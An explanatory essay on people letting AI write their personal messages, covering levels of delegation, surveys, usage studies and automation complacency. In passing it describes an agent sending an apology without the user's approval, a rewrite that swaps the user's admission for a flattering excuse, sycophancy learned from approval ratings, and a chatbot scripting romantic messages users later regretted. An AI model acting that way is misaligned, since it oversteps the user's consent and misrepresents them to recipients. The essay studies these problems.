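# Letting AI speak for you: over-reliance, authorship and trust in personal messages

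## What it means to let an AI speak for you

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system changes, extends or writes messages on behalf of one of them. It includes phone keyboards that correct typing mistakes, email programs that offer three ready replies, and chatbots that turn a one-line request into a finished letter of condolence. Agents, a newer kind of system, can also send the message through the user's accounts. Researchers in communication, psychology and computing study how this affects the messages and the people who send and receive them.

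Later papers quote the definition in Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), *AI-Mediated Communication*. It requires a computational agent that acts for one of the people involved by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" in pursuit of a communication goal. There must be people at both ends, which rules out a chat with Siri or a companion bot. The system must also work on the messages themselves. Hancock and colleagues exclude news-feed ranking and email filters, which shape what people see of each other, because a definition wide enough to include them would be useless for research. The definition still covers both a restored apostrophe and a love letter that the sender never read, so it helps to follow one case through different levels of assistance.

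### One apology at five levels

Suppose that Helen has missed the funeral of her friend Colin's mother, who gave Helen tea every Thursday for most of her school years. Helen had a shift at work that day and could have asked a colleague to swap, but she didn't, partly because she dreads funerals. Three days later she still hasn't written to Colin, and the longer she leaves it the harder it gets. She is tempted to have an AI write the message for her. This temptation is fairly common. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a paper on people who use AI to reframe their own thoughts, gives apologies and condolences as its examples of emotional work that users want to hand over.

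At the lowest level, Helen types the message herself: "Colin, Im so sorry I wasnt there. I could of swapped my shift and I didnt ask." The phone adds the apostrophes and changes "could of" to "could have". Helen wrote everything that matters in the message, including the hard part, admitting that she could have swapped her shift and didn't ask.

The second level is suggested wording. Helen types "I'm so sorry", the keyboard offers "for your loss", and she takes it because it's there. Or Colin writes first to say that he missed her on Friday, and the phone shows three replies that she can send with one tap. *Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2023) defines these "smart replies" as short, complete and plausible suggestions for answering a text message, offered to save the user time. Helen still chooses, but from a short menu. Wenker recounts that early versions of Google's Smart Reply suggested "I love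 you" more often than anything else, because the model had no information about whether the user was writing to a boss or a long-lost sibling. Google then filtered emotional statements, which leaves few useful suggestions for a message about a mother's death.

At the third level, Helen pastes in her own text and asks the AI for something warmer. It returns "Colin, I'm heartbroken that I couldn't be with you on Friday. Work kept me away, but you and your mum were in my thoughts all day." This version is warmer, but it replaces her admission, "I didn't ask", with "work kept me away".

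Helen contributes much less when she asks for a full draft. She types nine words, "apology to friend, missed his mum's funeral, had work", and gets four paragraphs, including a tribute to a remarkable woman, a line about grief having no timetable and an offer to help with anything at all. The draft leaves out the Thursdays because she didn't mention them. Sending it with little or no change would be complete scripting.

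At the fifth level, Helen has given an agent access to her calendar and messages and told it to catch up on anything she has let slide. It finds the funeral in her calendar but no message to Colin afterwards, so it writes and sends him an apology, which Helen may first learn about from his reply.

| Level | Who decides the content | Who words it | Who checks it | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
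| 1. Spelling correction | Helen | Helen | Helen, with the AI on spelling | Helen |
| 2. Suggested words or one-tap reply | Helen, from what the AI offers | The AI, in part or whole | Helen, at a glance | Helen |
| 3. Rewrite for tone | Helen, though the rewrite can alter it | The AI, from Helen's text | Helen | Helen |
| 4. Full draft from a short prompt | Mostly the AI | The AI | Helen, if she reads it | Helen |
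| 5. Agent | The AI, under a general instruction | The AI | Nobody, unless Helen has kept a right of approval | The AI |

Delegation means handing over part of the work of a message, and that work has at least these four parts. The levels in the table vary in two ways, which Hancock and colleagues call magnitude, the extent of the changes the AI makes, and autonomy, the degree to which it can make them without the sender's supervision. From the first level to the fourth, the increase is mostly in magnitude. Between the fourth and the fifth, only autonomy changes, and the text can stay exactly the same.

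A ladder also hides cases where how much an AI changes a message and how independently it acts don't rise together. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) puts these two dimensions, magnitude and autonomy, in a grid, and one of its boxes holds systems that make small changes without asking. Autocorrect belongs there because it changes little but acts more independently than a chatbot whose draft waits for Helen's approval. The paper focuses most on the box where both are high. It describes this combination as promising, but acknowledges that each party may end up in a different version of the conversation.

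Researchers disagree about how much Helen decides at the second level. Hancock and colleagues argue that the user of a smart reply keeps substantial agency, since she can pick a suggestion, edit one or ignore them all. Wenker thinks this overstates her agency, because people in a hurry barely choose and the suggestions put an answer in their heads that they would not otherwise have given. When the user taps one, Wenker argues, the recipient is "effectively talking to an AI impersonating the user". That seems too strong for a tapped "Thanks!", but it is more accurate for a reply to a friend who says he missed you at his mother's funeral.

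### Who is speaking

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the word "speaker" conflates three roles. The animator is the "sounding box" that physically produces the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, someone "committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, and nobody notices the distinction.

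Institutions routinely divide these roles among different people. *Participation* (2004), an essay that takes up Goffman's scheme, gives the example of a press secretary who reads out a statement, a speechwriter who composed it and a head of state who is responsible for it. In Goffman's own example, an interpreter gives a live translation of a speech that a third person wrote and that the original speaker is fully committed to.

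A text message isn't spoken, so the closest thing to an animator is whoever sends it. Goffman's author chooses both the sentiments and the words, and AI tools can split those two jobs. The rewrite for tone takes over the words and is supposed to leave the sentiments alone, though in Helen's case it doesn't quite do that. The full draft takes over most of both. With the agent, the AI also sends the message, so it becomes the animator as well.

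Helen remains the principal at every level. Colin will read the message, sent under her name, as her apology, and if it promises that she will come round on Sunday, he will expect her then. The AI has no friendship with Colin to repair. There is some evidence that readers still hold the sender responsible when the help is as basic as spellchecking. Hancock and colleagues cite research in which readers continued to blame writers, rather than the spellchecker, for spelling errors. It is harder to say whether Helen can stand behind words she has never read, a question that arises at the fifth level.

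### Relying too much

Delegation is still not a fault in itself. Helen may write badly, be writing in her third language, or be so ashamed that she would send nothing without help. Researchers worry about over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that one would have rejected or changed after adequate checking.

By that definition, over-reliance doesn't depend on how much of the text the AI wrote. If Helen reads the four-paragraph draft slowly, finds that she means every line and sends it unchanged, she hasn't over-relied on the AI. If she sends "work kept me away" but would have put her admission back had she read the sentence properly, she has over-relied on it, even though the change is only four words long. If she notices the change and prefers it because it lets her off, she has made a decision that may be cowardly but isn't over-reliance.

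Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less because it usually seems to work. Helen has had the same chatbot polish dozens of work emails without mishap, so she now only glances at each message, including Colin's. Wenker lists complacency and time pressure among the ways the choice of words passes from the person to the machine.

Both depend on trust calibration, the match between how much a person trusts something and how much trust it deserves. The trust a chatbot deserves varies within a message. A current one deserves a great deal on spelling and almost none on why Helen missed the funeral, which only Helen knows. A user can also trust it too little and rewrite text that was already good. Colin can misjudge the message too. He may take a scripted one as proof that Helen spent an evening feeling remorseful, or dismiss one she worked hard on because it reads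 a little too smoothly.

### Borrowed words before AI

People have long used other people's words for occasions like this, most obviously in sympathy cards. Sending one takes a little money, a trip to the shop and a day or two in the post, and Colin can see that a stranger wrote the verse. He cares about the line Helen wrote by hand underneath, and that she bothered to send a card.

Ghostwriters can be completely hidden, but they are expensive and slow, so private individuals have rarely had one. In fields where ghostwriters are routine, especially politics, audiences have a rough idea that they are used. Few listeners think a president wrote the whole speech alone or feel cheated when they learn who wrote it.

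A friend's help comes closest to what a chatbot does. It is free, and Colin will probably never hear of it. But Helen has to ask for it, which means telling somebody what she did, and it may take up the evening. The friend may know Colin, and may tell her that she can't blame work when she could have swapped the shift. A chatbot will raise that only if Helen has told it about the shift, which she doesn't have to do.

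Journalists and dating coaches compare using AI to write romantic messages to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the French play in which one man writes another's love letters. "Claude is the new Cyrano," the dating coach Carey Gaynes said of Anthropic's chatbot in an Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). The comparison is fair in that both kinds of suitor hide who wrote the words. But the suitor in the play needed a gifted poet who happened to love the same woman, while anyone with a phone can have a chatbot write messages in seconds, as often as they like, for little or no money.

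So Helen can now send a message that is as cheap as a card, as secret as a ghostwriter's work, and written specifically for Colin. No older form of borrowed speech offered ordinary people that combination. As early as 2020, when the tools were mostly smart replies and autocomplete, Hancock and colleagues observed that senders commonly did not disclose the AI's part and that their partners presumably took the words for the sender's own.

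### How common it is

The best evidence of what people do with chatbots comes from OpenAI's own records rather than from polls. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), economists at OpenAI and in universities, used automated classifiers to sort a sample of conversations by topic for their working paper *How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations. By July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT, and the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

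*What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, a press report on the paper, puts 8 per cent of the conversations in the paper's category of "personal writing or communication" generated from a prompt. Requests to edit or critique text the user had already written made up 10.6 per cent. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that across all kinds of writing, two-thirds of requests were for changes to the user's own text. Help at the third level therefore seems more common than help at the fourth, at least for writing in general.

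The 8 per cent is a share of conversations, not of people, and the sample covers only adults on consumer accounts. The figure leaves out personal messages that people pasted in for polishing, because those are counted as editing, along with essays and cover letters. It may well include personal writing that was never meant for a friend. In mid-2025 users were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day, and 8 per cent of that is 200 million. The number of letters is smaller, because one letter can take several rounds of prompting.

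Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later figures, from 100,000 conversations, show the work-related share of consumer messages continuing to fall steadily through December 2025. This shift towards personal use does not show that more people are having AI write their messages. In the earlier data, writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent of all use, according to UNU's summary, while searches for information grew.

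Only surveys count people rather than conversations, and nearly all of them are American. Their estimates of how many adults use AI to write messages range from about one in eight to one in three, depending on the question. The low figure comes from a February 2026 YouGov survey of 2,442 adults, which asked only about the past month and only about AI features built into messaging apps. Two-thirds had used none. Thirteen per cent had used them to draft a message from scratch, 13 per cent to rewrite or edit one (the groups may overlap), and 8 per cent had used suggested replies. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 adult citizens, covered AI tools of any kind, used at any time. Twenty per cent had used AI to write an email to someone, and 52 per cent said they would not consider it.

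The high figure comes from Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* (2026), a poll of 2,000 adults in December 2025. It found 45 per cent using AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts. The report presents this as a share of all respondents, but the firm's follow-up, *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, shows that it is a share of AI users. That is between 29 and 35 per cent of all adults, depending on whether one counts everybody who ever uses AI or only those who used it in the past month. The question also combines public posts with private messages to family and friends.

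Only the April survey gives much detail on levels of AI involvement. Among people who use AI to write, 45 per cent had it reword particular phrases, 32 per cent had it revise whole texts, 22 per cent had it write whole texts that they then edited and sent, and 14 per cent sent whole texts without editing them. About 41 per cent of the sample use AI to write at all, so the last group is roughly 6 per cent of adults. The question covered "documents or messages", so some of those unedited texts will have been work reports. None of these surveys recorded whether a message was an apology.

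Asking an AI for advice differs from asking it for words, though headlines often group the two together. Helen might ask a chatbot whether three days is too late, or whether she should mention the shift, and then write to Colin herself. This is AI-guided communication, the subject of *From Content to Strategy* (2026). One participant in that study, Richard, had fallen out with his parents. The AI's interpretation of the quarrel helped him see what they had intended and made him more willing to talk to them. It may have changed what he said to them, but he chose the words himself. In the *TIME* feature *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life*, Haupt (2026) describes people who do both, pasting in a boyfriend's text to ask what it really means and then having the chatbot draft the answer.

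Whether people more commonly ask AI for personal advice or have it write for them depends on whether one counts people or messages. In YouGov's April survey, 25 per cent had asked an AI for advice on a personal matter, slightly more than had used one to write an email. Verasight found that 11 per cent of adults had used AI for relationship or family advice. But in the ChatGPT records, relationships and personal reflection account for only 1.9 per cent of messages, less than a quarter of the share for personal writing. Surveys count someone who asked once the same as someone who asks daily, which may explain much of the gap.

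Broader figures on emotional use are even less helpful for estimating how many people send AI-written messages. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Elon University (2026) reported that 27 per cent of internet-using adults had turned to chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. Newsday reported that this category included entertainment, romantic chats and company when alone, as well as relationship advice, so it could include people who had never sent anyone text written by an AI.

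## How people come to hand over the wording

Surveys can measure how many people have had an AI write a message for them, but not how they came to do it. People often start when they receive a text they don't know how to answer.

Suppose Colin writes to Helen before she has worked out what to say to him: "Missed you Friday. Hope work was ok." The second sentence might be kind or a dig. Helen can't tell, so she pastes the message into a chatbot and asks whether Colin is angry with her.

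The chatbot has seven words from Colin, plus whatever Helen adds. It says he sounds hurt but wants to stay close, and it suggests a reply based on that interpretation. If Colin meant only what he wrote, the reply will respond to a complaint he never made. Helen sends it anyway, because it sounds better than anything she had come up with. Colin answers "no worries x", which is just as hard to read, so she pastes that into the chatbot too.

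From then on, the AI is interpreting Colin's answers to sentences it wrote itself. Helen still presses send, but she now mostly copies text between windows instead of writing. She asked for help with one text after another and never decided to hand over the conversation.

People describe the steps of this loop in public. Wang and Luppi (2026) collected accounts of AI in romantic communication in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*. One Reddit user asked ChatGPT what a partner "probably meant by the text" and whether he was upset. Another found that consulting it helped them calm down before replying. A writer for *Business Insider* uploaded the whole chat history of her relationship, and ChatGPT told her that her boyfriend was the better communicator.

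*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found the most extreme form of the loop in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In one group of conversations, most of which ran for 50 to 100 exchanges or more, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". The users asked what to say before nearly every message, sent the script with little or no change, and came straight back for the next one.

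### Why the words are the hard part

In Wang and Luppi's account, people usually have the feeling but lack the words. They divide emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's feelings to meet social expectations, into two kinds. Feeling labour is the inner work of producing and living with the emotion that a relationship calls for. Articulation labour is the work of putting that emotion into words that the other person can receive. Nobody can feel remorse on Helen's behalf, but a card, a friend or a chatbot can supply the words for her to send as her own.

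Users in the accounts most often describe AI as a kind of translator. One "knew I was sorry" but couldn't find a way to say it that didn't sound defensive. Another wrote that "the feeling was already there" and only the wording was missing. (Wang and Luppi lightly paraphrased Reddit posts to make the posters harder to trace, so these quotations are approximate.)

The comparison with a translator only partly fits Helen. She is sorry, but she hasn't decided how much to admit, so she doesn't yet have a settled message to translate. Wang and Luppi found a smaller group of users in a similar position, who went to the AI to find out what they felt. One couldn't tell anger from hurt until they had typed out the situation and ChatGPT had asked a question back. Such users treat the resulting feeling as their own, but the words the AI suggested may have influenced it. If a chatbot suggests "heartbroken"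 to Helen, who until then mainly felt guilty, she may come to think she felt heartbroken. Wang and Luppi concede that if this happens often, having a feeling and putting it into words are two ends of a spectrum rather than separate kinds of work.

People also turn to AI because they fear making things worse. Some write the message themselves, then ask the AI whether it sounds "too cold or too harsh". They can use its answer to predict their partner's reaction and revise until that prediction improves. This delegates less than asking for a draft, but its reliability depends on the chatbot's guess about someone it has never interacted with.

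Asking a chatbot is also easier than asking a friend. One interviewee in *From Content to Strategy*, who mostly wanted advice rather than drafts, said that asking people for help embarrassed him and made him feel he owed them a favour. Friends have done much of this work in the past, though not equally for everyone. Wang and Luppi draw on the philosopher Ellie Anderson, who describes women gathering to decode men's brief messages and compose replies, while many men grow up without learning to put feelings into words. A chatbot can both give advice and draft the message, and it is available to people who would never have asked a friend. Wang and Luppi's material doesn't show whether chatbots lighten the load that women have carried or add to it.

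These uses were mostly hypothetical not long ago. In late 2023, Fu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had ended a romance or a close friendship and asked them to imagine how AI might have helped (*Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?*, 2024). The interviewees had misgivings about involving AI at all, but they pictured it giving a neutral second opinion before the breakup and helping with wording and tone during it. Wang and Luppi's accounts, which run to 2026, include people using AI in all of these ways.

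If people are really handing over articulation, they should ask for help most when a message is hard to word, even if the feeling behind it is mild. Wang and Luppi therefore predict, but haven't tested, that people will use AI more for apologies, quarrels and ambiguous reproaches than for intense occasions that have a standard form of words. In Helen's message, "I'm so sorry about your mum" is a standard phrase, but there is no standard way to say "I could have swapped my shift".

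### The covert triad

Once the AI starts to interpret Colin, Helen is using it as more than a writing tool. Wang and Luppi call the result a covert triad, a relationship that appears to involve two people but in which a hidden third shapes what one of them says. The idea comes from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that adding a third person to a pair changes what kind of relationship it is. Unlike either member of a pair, the third person can mediate between the other two, side with one of them, or keep one person's secrets from the other.

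Only Helen knows that a third party, the AI, is involved in her exchange with Colin. A couple's therapist, by contrast, sits in the room with both partners. If Helen had consulted a mutual friend, Colin could at least have found out and asked the friend what was said. An AI has no stake in the friendship, and nothing in the message shows that it took part.

Wang and Luppi count the use of AI as a triad when the AI acts as a third party by interpreting the partner, weighing up the situation and proposing what to say and why. A program that only corrects spelling or suggests a synonym remains an instrument. The AI can be a third party even if it writes none of the message. If Helen asks it whether Colin is angry and then writes every word of the reply herself, she has still brought a third party into the friendship.

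Two people can also bring an AI into their conversation openly. In one account, a couple who kept arguing about chores turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to "translate" each side to the other. The woman wrote that it helped "because neither of us had to be the bad guy." Both partners knew what the AI was doing, so neither had anything to discover later.

Simmel held that intimacy depends on each person giving the other something they give to nobody else. By that standard, many friendships were compromised long before chatbots, since people have always shown each other texts and asked what they mean. Wang and Luppi's concept fits the loop better than it fits a single request for help with a birthday message. It also draws attention to Colin, whose words go to a company's system without his agreement. One of Fu and colleagues' interviewees balked at pasting in a partner's messages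 for that reason, because "it's also their texts".

The accounts don't show how much hidden use there is. Wang and Luppi analysed 131 items published between 2023 and 2026: 55 Reddit posts chosen from about 200, 41 videos chosen from 300, and 35 essays and pieces of journalism. Fewer than half (62) are first-person accounts by people who used AI. Of the rest, 26 come from partners on the receiving end, 36 are commentary, journalism or advice, and seven are satire or promotion, including an episode of *South Park*.

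Wang and Luppi chose varied and revealing cases to develop concepts, and they make no claim about how common anything is. They searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which lead to posts about discovering AI use and arguing over it. They say the collection probably over-represents covert and contested use. People also have little reason to post about a message that was well received and that nobody questioned. The posters are mostly Western and tend to be young, educated and at ease online, and their accounts are partly justifications. A statement such as "the feelings are mine" shows how people defend the practice, but it isn't independent evidence of what they felt.

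### Inside 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, studied a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. This avoided the problem of who chooses to post. To protect privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations.

Sharma and colleagues looked for situations in which a chatbot could leave people with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. The last of these, which they call action distortion potential, matters most for messages. It arises when a user largely delegates "value-laden" actions to the AI. In their example, somebody who cares about a forest but is short of time has an AI write a public comment on plans to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's position, they have acted against their own values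 without changing their mind. The term includes "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user's values are.

Helen's conversation would have gone through four stages. First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, would have checked whether it was worth examining, filtering out conversations such as coding help and those in which the user had malicious aims. Then a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, would have rated it on a written scale from none to severe and, if the rating was moderate or severe, looked for signs that the harm had happened. Next, Opus would have written a short description of what Helen and Claude each did. Finally, software would have grouped that description with similar ones, and a model would have summarised the group, using illustrative phrases rather than exact quotations.

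On the scale for action distortion, a mild rating covers someone who asks which of three phrasings sounds best in a text to a friend and then mixes two of them. A moderate rating covers people who repeatedly ask what they should do or say and get specific answers, as well as personal communications that the AI writes "without substantive user input". A severe rating is for people who hand over decisions across much of their lives, or all of their contact with romantic interests.

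Helen's nine-word request for a full apology would probably rate as moderate on the scale, no matter how carefully she read the draft before sending it. The scale measures delegation, so a high rating shows only that there was an opportunity for over-reliance.

| Conversations | Number | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,499,397 | 100% |
| Kept after screening | 110,233 | 7.35% |
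| Moderate or severe action distortion potential | 13,172 | 0.88% |
| Severe cases among these | about 250 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Cases among the 13,172 with signs of a regretted action | about 270 | 0.018% |

The approximate counts are calculated from published rates, and the rate for severe cases comes from Anthropic's summary of the study. The summary also gives rates of about 1 in 113 conversations for moderate cases and 1 in 47 for mild ones. The endless romantic scripting described earlier belongs to the severe group, about 250 conversations in a week's sample of 1.5 million. Nearly all of the 13,172 cases were moderate.

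Within those 13,172, the most common mechanism was complete scripting, in which Claude supplied something ready to use and the user appeared to use it unchanged. Personal relationships were the most common target, ahead of careers and money. Users asked for scripts outright ("write this for me") and tended to accept them with a word like "perfect". They pushed back less often than they accepted, though more often than users who had asked Claude for moral verdicts. In most groups, users delegated about as much throughout the conversation. They came back at each new decision rather than handing over bigger and bigger ones, as in the loop with Colin.

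The figure of 13,172 doesn't show how many people sent scripted personal messages. Complete scripting tops one ranking and personal relationships another, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many conversations involved both. The category also includes job applications, legal documents and decisions based on tarot cards. One group consisted of requests for complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, written to get past AI detectors. The rankings come from a model's coding of 235 group summaries, weighted by group size. During development, the team noticed that summaries didn't always accurately reflect the transcripts.

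The ratings are reasonably good but not precise. A human rated 50 conversations on all seven of the study's scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one step 96 per cent of the time. Action distortion was among the harder scales to rate. One step separates mild from moderate, so a one-step error can determine whether a conversation is included in the 13,172. In a separate test, the first screen removed about 12 per cent of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe on at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

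The figures also depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 40 per cent of the conversations involved software development, where this sort of delegation is rare. Roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. That figure is more informative about personal messages than the average over all conversations, although it includes false beliefs and moral verdicts as well as scripts.

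### Messages that people regretted

Sharma and colleagues call a case "actualised" when the harm appears to have happened. For actions, the conversation had to show that the user acted because of the AI's influence and then regretted it, resented it, or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgment. About 0.018 per cent of conversations met this standard, with a margin of error from 0.016 to 0.021 per cent.

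In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many came back upset. The summary gives phrases such as "I regretted it instantly", "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some users had lost a relationship, made a quarrel worse or been blocked by the recipient.

The figure of 50 may not be a true count. Sharma and colleagues' summary of users who acted on false beliefs also mentions about 50 cases, although such cases were well over twice as common overall. Fifty may be the number of descriptions the summarising model read. It is safer to say that a recognisable group of people in one week's sample sent messages with Claude's help and told Claude they regretted it.

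The true number of regretted messages is almost certainly higher. Helen would be counted only if she returned to the same conversation and complained. If Colin went quiet and she opened a new conversation to discuss it, or never used the chatbot again, the figure would leave her out. It would also leave her out if her original request had been rated only as mild. Some people also send a message that misrepresents them without noticing. Sharma and colleagues use a hundred million conversations a day to illustrate scale. At that volume, 0.018 per cent would be 18,000 a day, though people who use other chatbots may behave differently.

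But the figure can't serve as a failure rate for AI-written messages either. A user whose apology worked has no reason to come back and say so, and the study wouldn't count it if they did. The category also includes people who regretted a different kind of action, or who regretted relying on Claude at all. Confirmed cases are so rare that the team could check this classifier against only a handful. The study also doesn't compare these messages with ones people wrote themselves, many of which people also regret instantly.

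Users in this group described the messages as inauthentic, "like playing someone else's game". Their complaint, "It wasn't me", is more specific than ordinary regret. Someone who writes an angry text at midnight may wish they hadn't sent it, but they rarely doubt that it was theirs. We might expect something like this from Wang and Luppi's division of labour, since these users kept the feeling, left the wording to the AI, and then found that the two didn't match. Recipients who discover the AI's part can also feel cheated, but here the senders objected.

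### What users approve of

Users who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on Claude.ai share the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers over more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than rated conversations in general, as did conversations with the other two kinds of potential. The share was well below average in conversations with signs of a regretted action.

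That fall is partly a result of the method, because the classifier finds these cases by looking for complaints, and a user who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The higher approval in the much larger group is more interesting, but that evidence has weaknesses too. People choose whether to rate, and probably do so more often when a conversation was unusually good or bad. The rating covers the whole conversation rather than one reply. Users also weren't shown an alternative in which Claude asked questions instead of supplying a script, so the finding doesn't show that they would have liked that less.

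It still matters for how companies train chatbots. In a common method, people compare replies, and a second AI system, called a preference model, learns to predict which ones they will favour. Companies then use its scores to train the chatbot. If thumbs-up ratings fed straight into this process, they would tend to reward the complete script, because Helen can approve a draft before she sends it, and Colin, who receives it, has no way to rate it.

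Users' approval can affect what a chatbot's draft says as well as whether the chatbot offers one. *Position* (2026), which calls for training language models with users' well-being in mind, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches assistants to endorse whatever the user already believes. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering. Helen is likely to prefer the flattering "work kept me away" to a draft that says she never asked for the day off, and a system that learns from her preference will learn to leave that fact out.

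Sharma and colleagues tested whether a real preference model has this bias. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then selected the best reply from larger and larger sets. A bias for or against replies that take over would have made the model select them more or less often as the sets grew, but the rate barely changed.

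This preference model didn't push Claude towards taking over, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have done, or away from it. It sometimes picked a reply that took over when a better one was available. The prompts covered far more than messages and were deliberately extreme. The model that graded the replies was also inconsistent. It sometimes passed one reply and failed another with identical advice because the first had added something like "but you know best". A chatbot could therefore pass by writing Helen's whole apology and adding a polite reminder at the end.

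### Perhaps people want to defer

Sharma and colleagues raise a more favourable reading of the approval figures. People may approve of handing things over because they want to hand them over. On this view, a thumbs-up for a finished message means that somebody had a hard message to write, got a good one, and was grateful.

Deferring to others is often sensible. People let lawyers write their letters, and nobody thinks they have lost control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deference nor losing a skill is necessarily a problem, and point to people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. Deference becomes a problem when someone no longer understands their situation or no longer acts on their own values. A person who is exhausted, frightened of an ex-partner or bad at writing may act on their values better with a script than without one.

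The favourable reading also fits what users did. Anthropic describes people "voluntarily ceding" their own agency, "and Claude obliging rather than redirecting". Only about one in fifty of the moderate and severe cases contained any sign of regret. Even if the true rate is several times higher, most of these users may have been content.

Wanting to defer is not always a considered choice, which weakens this reading. Moderate and severe potential for distortion was more common when users were in distress, had come to depend on the AI, were attached to it, or treated it as an authority. Signs of actual harm were also more common in these conversations, with the strongest links for authority and attachment. These correlations cover all three kinds of distortion, and they don't show that distress or dependence caused anything. But they make it harder to assume that the people who hand over the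 most have thought about it most carefully.

The comparison with GPS is useful only if writing to Colin, like finding north, is a means to an end that a device can take over without loss. Writing a text about what time to meet probably is. The comparison is weaker for an apology, because part of Helen's task is deciding what to admit, and she can't be sure that a draft reflects her values until she has decided. The thumbs-up ratings and transcripts can't show how many users had made that decision. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them over several conversations, which would at least let researchers ask them again after the other person had replied.

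## Why drafts are sent without proper checking

Even people who are glad to hand over the wording usually mean to read it before it goes out. Helen asks for her apology during a ten-minute break at work, gets four paragraphs in a few seconds and reads them to the end. Nothing sounds wrong, so she sends them. If Colin asked, she would honestly say that she had checked the message. But she only checked that it read well, and never considered whether it was fair to blame work for her absence.

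### How checking lapses

A theory older than chatbots best explains Helen's mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and decision aids. They found that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and monitoring the machine competes with their other tasks for attention. People tend to monitor a machine less when it has been working well. The review links complacency to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. People with this bias act on bad advice and overlook problems the machine failed to point out.

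Experts and beginners are both prone to complacency and automation bias. Practice alone doesn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If this is also true of people using chatbots, a reminder to check before sending won't help Helen much, because she already meant to check.

Chatbots' fluency may also discourage checking. People's writing usually shows when they are rushed or unsure, but an AI draft reads equally smoothly whether or not its contents are right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that users can mistake polish for reliability. It adds that people who rate AI replies often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct. The effect of fluency on checking is plausible but not yet established. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical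 reasoning, found no direct test of whether fluent text strengthens automation bias.

There is better evidence that a run of good results makes people less careful. The same review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced. Dozens of trouble-free work emails have probably had much the same effect on Helen as the first ten suggestions had on the radiologists.

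Checking less as a tool improves can be sensible. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and always finds any error. If one draft in five has an error, Helen spends ten minutes, on average, per error caught. If one in fifty does, she spends an hour and forty minutes, which isn't worth it for messages about where to park. But the habit becomes a problem when she carries it over to Colin's message, where a single bad sentence could do real damage.

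Checking an apology will also probably take longer than two minutes. Helen has to recall what happened, decide how much to admit and compare the draft with that, which is most of the work she was hoping to avoid. Doctors have had a similar problem. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which primary care doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, saved no time on replying and sent longer replies.

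The sender's job changes too, from writing the message to approving it. If Helen wrote the message from scratch, she could hardly explain her absence without thinking about the shift. When she approves a draft, she only looks for errors in the text, and nothing in the text shows her that "I didn't ask" is missing. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, makes the same point about doctors, who may find omissions especially hard to spot because they have to recognise what is absent.

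### A measure of over-reliance

A simple way to measure over-reliance is to count only the drafts that a person ought to have caught:

over-reliance rate = flawed drafts accepted ÷ flawed drafts shown

Suppose the chatbot writes 40 messages for Helen in a month, and eight contain something she would change if she noticed it. She fixes two and sends the other six as they are. Her over-reliance rate is 6 ÷ 8, or 75 per cent. She accepted 38 of the 40 drafts, but that figure is a poor measure of her checking, because 32 of them needed no changes.

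The next month she gets a better model, and only two of the 40 drafts are flawed. She misses both. Her over-reliance rate rises to 100 per cent, but the share of her messages sent with an error falls from 15 to 5 per cent. The over-reliance rate measures vigilance, so estimating harm also requires knowing how often drafts are flawed and how much each flaw matters.

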